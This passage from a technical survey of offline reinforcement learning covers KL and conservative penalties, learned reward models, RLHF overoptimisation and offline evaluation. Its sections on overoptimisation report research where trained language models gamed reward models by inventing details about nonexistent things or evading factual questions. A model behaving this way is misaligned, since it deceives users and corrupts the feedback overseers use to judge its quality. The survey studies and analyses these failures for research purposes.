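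The ratings were still low, however. Jaques and colleagues note that the trained agents drew more positive reactions than the original language model but were not rated higher for quality. The penalty prevented the damage that reinforcement learning had done without it, but whether the training was worthwhile depended on the reward. Training on sentiment alone gave a higher total rating, 15.40, than training on the combined reward.

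### Penalising the value function or only the policy

A developer can apply the penalty in two places. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a common framework called BRAC (behaviour regularised actor-critic) to compare them. With a value penalty, the training target for a logged transition is

$$r + \gamma\left[Q(s',a') - \alpha\,D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s'),\pi_b(\cdot\mid s')\big)\right]$$

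where *a′* is the agent's action in the next state and *D* is a divergence such as KL. The policy then maximises Q minus αD in the current state. With policy regularisation, the penalty appears only in that second step, and the target is the ordinary one.

Suppose the agent can go from state A to state B, where a familiar action is worth 1 and a rare action, which the behaviour policy took 1% of the time, has an estimated value of 5. With α = 0.5 and a KL penalty, the agent would take the rare action in B about 97% of the time under both policy regularisation and the value penalty. With γ = 0.9, policy regularisation values going to B at about 4.4. The value penalty lowers this to 2.4 because it subtracts the penalty for the agent's later departure from the behaviour policy in B. If stopping in A gives a reward of 3, the agent will usually stop under the value penalty but go to B under policy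 regularisation.

The comparison used four simulated robots. For each, the team trained a policy part of the way and logged a million transitions under each of five levels of added noise. They tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength per method and robot, and kept the one with the best real returns. Averaging their results over the five logs gives:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
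|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy, without noise | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
| Copying the log | 1,251 | 3,908 | 559 | 1,205 |
| KL penalty in the policy update only | 2,233 | 6,074 | 2,040 | 2,860 |
| KL penalty in the value function too | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |

The value penalty did better by 2% to 17%, and usually did better with other divergences too, but it was slightly more sensitive to its settings. The choice of divergence made no consistent difference, although Wu, Tucker and Nachum found that reusing one divergence's settings for another could make the second look worse than it was.

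Later results have mostly been unfavourable to the value penalty. *FOCAL* (2020), which trains one agent on several related tasks, reports that complex tasks such as Ant usually required an extremely strong value penalty, which produced very large negative values and exploding gradients. It found that policy regularisation kept the values close to the real ones. However, *BRAC+* (2021) proves that values can diverge under policy regularisation too.

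Putting the penalty in the reward has two advantages. First, the value of an action includes the penalties for departures the agent will make later, as in the example with A and B. Second, the developer can keep an existing solver. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, already includes the term −α log π as a bonus for randomness, so only α log $\pi_b$ is new. An agent that plans in a table or a learned model can add this new term to the reward. Without a model, the developer has to compute it for the agent's own next action, as BRAC and anti-exploration both do.

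The disadvantage is that the penalty usually has to be estimated, because the behaviour policy is unknown. If a fitted behaviour policy gives an action a probability of 0.1% when the true figure is 1%, the penalty is too large by 2.3α. Bootstrapping passes this error back to earlier states, and if the same error occurs at every step with γ = 0.99, it adds up to 230α.

### Similar restraint without a new reward

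Conservative Q-learning, introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, needs no estimate of the behaviour policy. It leaves the reward alone and trains the Q-function to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{log}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

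The first term is a soft maximum over all actions, so minimising it lowers the highest values. The second raises the values of logged actions. The last is the usual squared error between each logged action's value and its Bellman target.

Suppose the log contains only one action for a state, correctly valued at 1, and the network values an unlogged action at 5. The soft maximum puts 98% of its downward push on the unlogged action. The logged action's value gets a net upward push of the same size, but its Bellman error pulls it back towards 1. Nothing in the log pulls the unlogged action's value back up, so it keeps falling.

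Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value never exceeds its true value, although single actions may still be overrated. They also prove, for a related version of the objective, that the resulting policy is the one that maximises return in the empirical MDP minus a penalty for departing from the logged behaviour. That penalty amounts to subtracting

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

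from the reward at each step. Conservative Q-learning is therefore closer to a surrogate reward than it looks, but its penalty on rare actions is much harsher. If the behaviour policy took an action 1% of the time and the agent always takes it, the KL penalty is 4.6α and this one is 99α.

Trained on logs that mixed random and expert behaviour, conservative Q-learning scored between 91 and 111 with three simulated robots, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. BRAC with a value penalty scored between 2 and 11. When the logs came from a single mediocre policy, the two methods scored similarly except on Hopper, where conservative Q-learning scored 58 and BRAC scored 32.

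Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*, restrict the values and the policy separately. Their value constraint adds a penalty to the training loss for each logged pair (*s*, *a*):

$$\Big[\max_{\hat a\sim\pi} Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s,a)\Big]_+^2$$

The maximum runs over a few actions sampled from the agent's policy, and the plus sign means negative differences count as zero. In the last example the penalty is (5 − 1)² = 16, and it falls to zero once no sampled action has a higher value than the logged one. This limits the pessimism, but the penalty also applies when the logged action was a poor choice. Their policy constraint adds λ log π(*a*|*s*) for logged actions to the policy's objective. As λ grows, the method approaches behaviour cloning.

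Over 32 benchmark tasks, the total score was 1,397 with both constraints and 174 with neither, and the value constraint contributed more. Conservative Q-learning totalled 1,245 and behaviour cloning, which simply copies the log, totalled 984. The two BRAC variants scored 435 and 383, less than half the total for behaviour cloning. With an expert's log for HalfCheetah, where staying close to the data should be enough, they scored about zero and behaviour cloning scored 107. BRAC's earlier success evidently depended on its setting, and perhaps on the careful tuning. Scores for conservative Q-learning also varied between studies. Fakoor and colleagues ran its published code in the two largest robot mazes and got 0, where Kumar and colleagues had reported about 15.

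The simplest alternative is the imitation term in TD3+BC, whose policy maximises

$$Q(s,\pi(s)) - \alpha\,\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2$$

for each logged action *a*. The term needs no behaviour policy and never enters a bootstrapped target. But if half the logged drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest squared distance to both is to drive into it.

### When the behaviour policy is mediocre

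The main objection to all these methods is that they tie the agent to the behaviour policy that produced the data. Suppose a delivery robot's log records 1,000 visits each to a hall and a ledge. In the hall, the behaviour policy took a slow route 950 times, for an average reward of 1, and a shortcut 50 times, for an average of 2. On the ledge, it walked straight on 999 times, for an average of 1, and stepped sideways once. That step happened to earn 2, but its true average is −10.

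The estimated rewards are the same in both places, so a KL-penalised agent can tell them apart only by how often the behaviour policy took each action:

| α | Takes the shortcut | True average reward in the hall | Steps sideways | True average reward on the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 1.13 | 0.3% | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 74% | 1.74 | 5% | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 2.00 | 96% | −9.52 |

No value of α works well in both places. A strong penalty keeps the agent on the slow route even though 50 trials support the shortcut, and a weak penalty leads it off the ledge.

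*Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that in real logs the variety of behaviour often differs between states. Drivers nearly all stop at a red light, but they merge onto a motorway in many different ways, most of them not very good. The paper proves that when this difference is large enough, a penalty of uniform strength may allow little safe improvement over the behaviour policy, even with the best possible α. In a maze of wide rooms and narrow corridors, conservative Q-learning copied the aimless logged moves in the rooms and got stuck. With a weaker penalty, it hit the corridor walls.

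They reply with a support constraint, which lets the agent choose freely, but only among actions that the behaviour policy sometimes took. With a cut-off of 1%, the robot always takes the shortcut and earns 2 and 1. The cut-off is essential because the sideways step also appears in the data, and a support constraint alone doesn't correct for lucky rewards when an action was logged only a few times. A penalty based on counts can also separate these two cases, since 50 trials are much better evidence than one.

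Singh and colleagues approximate a support constraint by changing which actions' values conservative Q-learning lowers. The original method raises the values of all logged actions, including common bad ones. Their version, ReDS, trains a second policy to find actions that are common in the log but have low estimated values, and applies half of the penalty to them. The agent can then concentrate on the good logged actions, while actions outside the log remain penalised. ReDS reached the goal in 80% of attempts in the maze.

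They also made four new logs for a simulated four-legged robot in larger mazes, with behaviour that varied more in some places than in others. ReDS scored 73, 74, 53 and 45, against 55, 73, 42 and 50 for conservative Q-learning. It was clearly better only on the two logs with the most uneven behaviour. Two earlier support-based methods scored 0 on all four. The results come from three seeds and use the best checkpoint from each run, which the team found by testing in the simulator.

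The standard benchmark shows little of this difference. Singh and colleagues measured how much the divergence between a trained policy and the behaviour policy varied from state to state, and found a standard deviation of 2 on two standard maze logs and 9 to 18 on their own. This may explain why Wu, Tucker and Nachum saw no clear benefit from support matching in a brief test three years earlier. They suspected that noise in their logs varied the states more than the actions taken in any one state.

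### How the methods rank now

In recent comparisons, the imitation term has performed better than its simplicity would suggest. In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) started from TD3+BC, added deeper networks and layer normalisation, and gave the policy and the value function separate squared-distance penalties. The resulting method, ReBRAC, had an average score of 81.2 over 18 locomotion logs, against 73.6 for conservative Q-learning and 70.3 for a well-tuned TD3+BC. On six robot mazes, ReBRAC averaged 76.8, conservative Q-learning 50.6 and TD3+BC 28.7.

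Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026), in *ReBRAC-v2*, then dropped the value penalty, which had made little difference in the original tests and needed its own coefficient. They kept the imitation terms in the policy update and added the log-likelihood of the logged actions, using a policy network that can represent several distinct ways of acting. On 50 tasks from OGBench, a newer and harder collection of simulated robot problems, the average scores were:

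| Method | How it stays near the log | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Copies it | 2.8 |
| Implicit Q-learning | Updates values using logged actions only | 23.4 |
| ReBRAC | Penalties in both policy and value function | 31.0 |
| FAC | Policy penalty, plus a value penalty on unlikely actions | 50.2 |
| ReBRAC-v2 | Imitation terms in the policy update only | 74.8 |

The best of the other competing methods scored 52.3. The lead also held on the 40 tasks the developers had not used for tuning, at 74.1 to 54.2.

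This is weak evidence about where a penalty belongs, because much else changed too. On six development tasks, swapping the optimiser for a more common one cut the average from 63.7 to 22.2 when nothing else was retuned. Leaving out the squared- and absolute-distance terms cut it to 7.4, or 18.7 after retuning. The main ablations did not include a version with the value penalty restored. The new method also did worse than the old one on a task of moving two cubes, 8.3 against 12.2, and its developers have no firm explanation.

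The order looks different without much tuning. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three of the methods at their default settings on families of related tasks. Implicit Q-learning was the most robust, conservative Q-learning was about as good, and TD3+BC was generally worse.

Published scores for a single method can mislead because they vary between papers. On eight locomotion logs, *In-Context Compositional Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an average of 76 for ReBRAC, slightly below conservative Q-learning at 78 and implicit Q-learning at 77. ReBRAC's developers had reported an average of 93 on logs with the same names. Different settings or versions of the logs may account for the gap. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more general cause,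 which is that the amount of tuning in the real environment varies between papers and often goes unreported.

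## When the reward itself is learned from a batch

Conservative Q-learning, ReBRAC and competing methods need a log with a reward for every transition, but many logs have no rewards. A camera can record a robot arm for months at little cost, though someone has to watch the recordings to label which attempts succeeded. Developers therefore train a reward model on whatever labels, demonstrations or preferences they have, then train the agent to maximise the model's predictions. The reward model can overfit its small batch before the agent starts learning.

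### Memorised demonstrations

Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, had a few expert demonstrations and many unlabelled episodes of mixed quality. They trained a reward model *R*, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{expert}}\left[\log R(s)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{unlabelled}}\left[\log\left(1-R(s)\right)\right]$$

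This loss is lowest when every expert state gets a reward of 1 and every unlabelled state gets 0. With few demonstrations, a network can achieve that by memorising the expert states, and then it also gives 0 to the successes in the unlabelled episodes.

They took two general precautions. They trained the reward model on randomly altered copies of its inputs, which are harder to memorise. They also trained it on only half of the unlabelled episodes, so that the other half got their rewards from a model that had never seen them. The agent learned from all the episodes.

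A third change corrects for the hidden successes. If a share η of the unlabelled states are successes, then

$$(1-\eta) \times \text{loss on failures} = \text{loss on unlabelled states} - \eta \times \text{loss on successes}$$

and the demonstrations provide an estimate of the last term. The team set η to 0.5.

They tested the method on four tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with 8,000 episodes, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations. On two of the tasks the average returns were:

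| Training | Sliding a block | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
| Copying every episode | 103 | 210 |
| Reward of 1 for expert states, 0 for all others | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model with both precautions | 173 | 232 |
| The same, corrected for hidden successes | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

Żołna and colleagues describe the third row as what a fully overfitted reward model would produce. It did much worse than the regularised model on the sliding task and somewhat worse on the stacking task. But they don't report results for a reward model with neither precaution or with only one, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

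### Zero rewards and penalised predictions

Sometimes a small part of the log is labelled with true rewards. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave all the other transitions the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero. This can be harmless. If 1% of the transitions for every state-action pair have labels, every average reward falls to about 1% of its true value, and scaling all rewards by the same factor leaves the best policy unchanged. The extra transitions also improve the agent's estimates of where its actions lead.

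Filling in zeros for missing rewards can misrank actions when the labelled share differs between them. Suppose that holding the green light has a true average reward of 4, with 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled cases, and switching has a true average of 6, with 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled cases. The zeros lower these averages to 2 and 0.6, so holding the green light looks better than switching even though it is worse.

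Yu and colleagues prove a bound in which this bias grows in proportion to the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the error from having too little data grows with its square. More data can therefore be worth some bias in long tasks. They tested this on Hopper with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones, using conservative Q-learning throughout:

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero rewards | Zero rewards, selected transitions | True rewards for all |
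|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero rewards lowered the score in two rows, apparently for different reasons. When mediocre data was added to an expert's, true rewards did no better than zeros, so the false labels did not cause the drop. When random data was added to mediocre data, true rewards would have given 38.9 instead of 9.9, so the false labels probably did cause it. Adding only the unlabelled transitions with high conservative value estimates helped in both cases.

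Predicting the missing rewards often did worse than setting them to zero, though it seems more sensible. In two robot mazes, agents trained on predicted rewards scored 0, while those trained with zero rewards scored 83 and 33. Yu and colleagues explain that training steers a policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas a label of zero can never be too high. Prediction did much better on some tasks than others. In simulated household tasks, agents trained on predicted rewards closed a door 99% of the time, against 12% with zero rewards, but never opened one, against 52% with zero rewards.

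Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two approaches. They train several reward models on the labelled data and give each transition the reward

$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\left\{\mu(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),\; 0\right\}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' predictions. With *k* = 2, a prediction of 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.5, while one of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.5 becomes 0. When labels are very scarce, every reward falls to zero and the method turns into that of Yu and colleagues.

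For rewards and transitions that are linear in *d* known features, they prove that the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0}}$$

Here $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled transitions, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each set covers the best policy, with higher values meaning better coverage. Adding unlabelled data, however much, shrinks only the first term, because those data contain no information about reward. Hu and colleagues report significant improvements over both zero rewards and plain prediction in simulated walking, navigation and manipulation.

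Later work has varied both the penalty and the labelling. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lowers only the reward estimate, which is simpler than finding a lower bound for the Q-function or the transitions. *LEASE* (2024) filters labels instead of penalising them, keeping one only if the reward models' predictions are confident and agree with one another, which may leave a narrower set of data. The second term shrinks only with labels, so it also matters which transitions people label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) chooses them by combining the reward model's uncertainty with the transition's relevance to the current policy.

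### Preferences as a batch

Chatbot developers usually collect comparisons instead of rewards. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers train a reward model on these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The language model keeps generating new responses, so it is not strictly a batch agent. In the basic procedure, however, nobody judges those responses. The set of comparisons is fixed, and the reward model has to extrapolate from it, just as a value function extrapolates from a batch.

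The standard assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that a response with reward $r_i$ beats one with reward $r_j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}$$

The reward model is fitted by maximum likelihood, which means minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{r(\text{winner}_k)}}{e^{r(\text{winner}_k)}+e^{r(\text{loser}_k)}}$$

In their 2024 paper on iterative data smoothing, Zhu and colleagues use an example with three responses to show how minimising this loss can produce wrong reward estimates. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of responses 1 and 2, but only one of responses 1 and 3. Response 1 should win about 731 of the thousand, which puts the estimated gap between responses 1 and 2 close to its true value of 1. With only one comparison between responses 1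 and 3, widening the estimated gap in the winner's favour always lowers the loss, so the gap grows without limit. Response 3 has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, in which case the policy chooses it and receives a reward of 0.

Stopping early avoids this error. After one gradient step from equal rewards, each response's estimate is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Even if response 3 has won its only comparison, that difference is just 1, against about 461 for response 1. This may explain why developers commonly train reward models for a single pass through the data. However, one step can leave the estimates far from the true rewards.

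### A pessimistic estimate

An earlier paper by the same three researchers proves that maximum likelihood can fail however many comparisons there are. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In their counterexample, the first feature has a true weight of −1 and the second a weight of 0.1:

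| Response | Features present | True reward | Estimate if response 2 beats response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | −0.9 | About 1.5 |
| 2 | First | −1 | About 1.4 |
| 3 | Neither | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Second | 0.1 | About 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2. These responses differ only in the second feature, so the comparisons determine its weight accurately. The only evidence about the first feature is a single comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 wins that comparison with a probability of 27%, and when it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight as large as the model allows. The policy then picks response 1 and loses 1 compared with response 4. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 add no information about the first feature, so the expected loss stays above 0.1.

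The pessimistic method finds every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the data, then scores each policy by the set that gives it the lowest value. Responses 1 and 2 get low scores because the first weight could still be very negative. Response 4 depends only on the second weight, so its penalty shrinks as comparisons accumulate. With high probability, the loss is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. The penalty works like the count penalty, but it depends on how many comparisons are between a response with a feature and one without it.

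The guarantee requires known features and a limit on the size of the rewards, and a neural network may have neither. Without the limit, the estimate for response 3 in the three-response example can be infinite, and subtracting a finite penalty changes nothing. The pessimistic estimate also overfitted in a 2024 simulation that had no such limit.

### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing to get a similar effect in neural networks without computing any uncertainty. Each comparison starts with a label *y* of 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Every round of training then has three steps:

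1. Update the reward model by gradient descent on the current labels, with step size α.
2. Use the updated model to predict the probability *p* that the first response wins.
3. Replace each label *y* with (1 − β)*y* + β*p*.

The method depends on how fast the estimated rewards change relative to the labels. The more often a pair of responses appears in the data, the faster the estimated gap between their rewards changes, while every label moves at a rate set by β. For a common pair, the gap gets close to its proper value before the labels have changed much. For a rare pair, the model still predicts about 0.5 when the labels start to move, so they move towards 0.5 and training stops widening the gap. With β = 0.7 and a prediction of 0.5, a label of 1 falls to 0.65 after one round, 0.545 after two and about 0.51 after three.

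The supporting theory covers less than this. Zhu and colleagues analyse the method with equations in which all comparisons of a pair share one label. The only stationary point of these equations is a reward gap of zero and a label of one half, which means no preference, so training has to stop before it gets there. The actual algorithm gives each comparison its own label and can also settle wherever the labels match the predictions. The theorem about common pairs assumes that labels have barely moved by the end of training, which is not true with β = 0.7, the value used for language models.

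In those experiments, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. With ordinary training, the loss on new comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data, while with smoothing it kept falling. The team then trained language models against the best checkpoint of each reward model. The true reward kept rising with the smoothed reward model but eventually fell with the ordinary one, so early stopping alone was evidently not enough to prevent the decline.

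### How overoptimisation stands

In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton published the reward curves that most later work starts from. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the 2023 study used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so it could measure any policy's true reward. As optimisation moved the policy away from its starting point, the true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence between the current and starting policies, then declined.

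Aouad and colleagues measured how the peak true reward depends on the amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised by generating up to 8,192 responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward. The peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the logarithm itself fitted the smallest models about as well.

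Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, no policy can improve on the starting one by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with *p* = 1 and no limit on *K*, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling only from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests letting the policy move further from its starting point as data accumulate, with *K* growing like log *M*.

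Selecting among responses is simpler than training a policy on them. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran reinforcement learning with a KL penalty on small models from the Qwen and Llama families. They trained a reward model from each family on the same pool of comparisons, matched the two for accuracy on held-out data, and used two larger reward models as the gold standard. The true reward levelled off while the predicted reward kept rising. They also asked each policy factual questions, and questions about studies, laws and towns that do not exist:

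| Language model | Reward model | Share of predicted gain that was not real | Factual questions unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | – | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | – | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen reward model favoured confident detail, so policies trained on it learned to make it up. Policies trained on the Llama reward model, which favoured signs of diligence, mostly explained how to look the answer up. Both reward models were about 80% accurate on held-out comparisons, and this figure did not indicate that one would encourage fabrication and the other evasion.

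The policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to commercial chatbots. Other papers describe the same general problem. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that methods without a separate reward model also get worse as the policy moves further from its starting point. It adds that retraining reward models on new feedback slows overoptimisation, but helps less each time.

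### Low estimates, KL penalties and ceilings

One remedy is to train several reward models and optimise a low estimate, such as the minimum of their scores. If three models give one response 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9 and another 5.0, 1.5 and 0.5, the second has the higher average but the lower minimum. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), earlier work found that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward-model errors. They do not eliminate it, partly because, as Wang and colleagues note, models that share their pretraining tend to make the same mistakes. If all three models overrate responses with invented detail, the minimum score for those responses will also be too high.

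The usual remedy is a KL penalty like the one Jaques and colleagues used, but measured from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model usually scores only the finished response, while the penalty applies to every token (a word or part of one). Wang and colleagues found that the true reward fell from its peak by at most 0.007 standard deviations under stronger penalties and by 0.067 under the weakest one. Each penalty strength was either tested in only one run or exploratory, but the results support their view that the penalty turned a decline into a plateau.

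#### When a KL penalty is not enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*² under the original policy, and that the extreme scores are all errors. If a new policy raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, the average score rises by at least about 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it instead raises the chance of a score above a million to one in 100,000, the average rises by about the same amount, but the divergence is only 0.00015. The policy then behaves almost exactly as before, and its responses are no better despite the higher average score.

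With light tails, this trick requires a large KL divergence. If the chance of a score above *t* is $e^{-t}$, both changes require a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is itself light-tailed with no upper limit.

They then examined two open reward models. On 16,000 chatbot responses, one model's scores were roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. A search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest scores, in text so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 for a gain of less than 0.03. Current reward models therefore probably avoid this failure. But their errors are unlikely to be independent of quality, so the reassuring theorem may not apply either, and the fabrication that Wang and colleagues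 found did not depend on extreme scores.

#### Clipping a learned reward

A bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. If typical scores are near zero and every score above 5 counts as 5, responses that occur 1% of the time can add only about 0.05 to the average. The bound must apply to each response. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting only the average score does not help, because rare extreme responses can still push the average close to its limit while barely increasing KL divergence.

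Capping a learned reward at *c* uses the same function, min(*r*, *c*), as the surrogate reward clipping of Wu and colleagues, and both apply it before averaging. But their cap covered only local, logged rewards. A reward model scores every new response directly, so capping its score limits the whole learned reward, including any extrapolation errors. The cap protects more in this setting because a complete response gets a single score, with no bootstrapped value after it.

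A cap can make two responses' scores equal, but it can't reverse their order. If a reward model gives an invented citation 3 and an honest admission of ignorance 1, a cap of 5 changes nothing, a cap of 2 narrows the gap, and a cap of 1 makes the two equal. Smooth limits can't reverse the order either. Żołna and colleagues used an S-shaped function to keep rewards between 0 and 1, but a memorising model could still give hidden successes a reward of 0.

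### Would more data help?

A reward model's error consists of overfitting, which would disappear with unlimited data of the same kind, and misspecification, which would remain. The three-response error is overfitting, because a thousand comparisons of responses 1 and 3 would correct it. Filling in zero rewards deliberately misspecifies the reward, and Hu and colleagues point out that the resulting bias stays constant as the unlabelled data grow.

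The errors that Wang and colleagues found are harder to classify. The gold models gave lower scores to answers that repeated a user's false suggestion, so the smaller models could in principle have learned to do the same from their judgements. But the training prompts rarely contained false premises or unanswerable questions. A few thousand comparisons on such prompts might therefore have helped a lot, whereas adding more like the existing ones might have made little difference.

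Tests with a gold reward model mostly measure the first kind of error, because the same model provides both the labels and the final score. Iterative data smoothing passed such a test, but Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that with human data, bias may contribute to overoptimisation as well as the variance they studied.

Pessimism has the same limitation. Suppose human judges cannot check facts and prefer an invented citation to an honest "I don't know" in 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry estimate of the reward gap is about 0.41 in favour of the invented citation. With 100 comparisons, a penalty of two standard errors cancels this advantage. With 10,000 comparisons, the penalty is only about 0.04, so the agent chooses the invented citation.

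## Choosing and checking the regularisation without the environment

The comparisons don't show that two standard errors, though a conventional size for a penalty, is the right one. Every method described so far requires the developer to choose a number like this, called a hyperparameter, such as a ceiling on the reward, a weight on a penalty or a time to stop training. Results can depend heavily on the choice. In one small grid, count penalties worked only near a single value of κ.

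People turn to batch learning because they can't try out many agents in the environment, so they can't choose the regularisation by training an agent with each setting, running them all and keeping the best. Jackson and colleagues distinguish training one policy and deploying it directly from training several and testing them in the environment first. Many papers on offline reinforcement learning in effect do the second.

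### Estimating returns from the log

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that a different policy collected. One method is importance sampling. Another is to learn a model of the environment from the log and run the policy in it. A third, fitted Q evaluation, uses the same sequence of regressions as fitted Q iteration, but replaces the maximum over actions with the value of the action the policy would take.

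Picking the policy with the highest estimate brings back the problem of the eleven options. Suppose ten cautious policies each have a true return of 50, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Ten bolder policies, which depart further from the logged data, each have a true return of 40, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 15. One of the bolder policies will then have the highest estimate almost 90% of the time.

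*A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) reviewed earlier benchmark studies and concluded that no evaluation method was reliable across tasks and realistic logs. These methods also have their own hyperparameters. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) found that the best setting for its evaluator varied between environments. The developer doesn't know the policies' true values, so choosing that setting is a second selection problem.

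Newer methods do somewhat better. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces TOReL, whose offline metric had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the ten tasks where the methods could be compared, TOReL achieved such a correlation on six, fitted Q evaluation on four and importance sampling on one. When some interaction with the environment is possible, it is usually worth using. In *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies chosen by off-policy evaluation typically scored lower than those chosen with 160,000 steps of online testing.

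Ranking agents by their own critics' values takes less work. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains controllers to hold buses at stops to keep the buses running at regular intervals, compared these values with simulated returns. The agents that failed to learn had both low values and low returns, so the ranking can at least identify failures.

It is a poor way to choose the strength of a penalty, however. In the example of states A and B, the agent without a penalty gave A a higher value than the penalised agent did, but earned nothing. An agent can also perform well even if its critic ranks actions poorly. *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents* (Fu, Wu and Boulet, 2022) compared the action rankings of four algorithms' critics with those of a near-optimal online agent. Over nine logs, the average rank correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.16, and many of the best-performing agents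 had correlations close to zero.

### Reading the training curves

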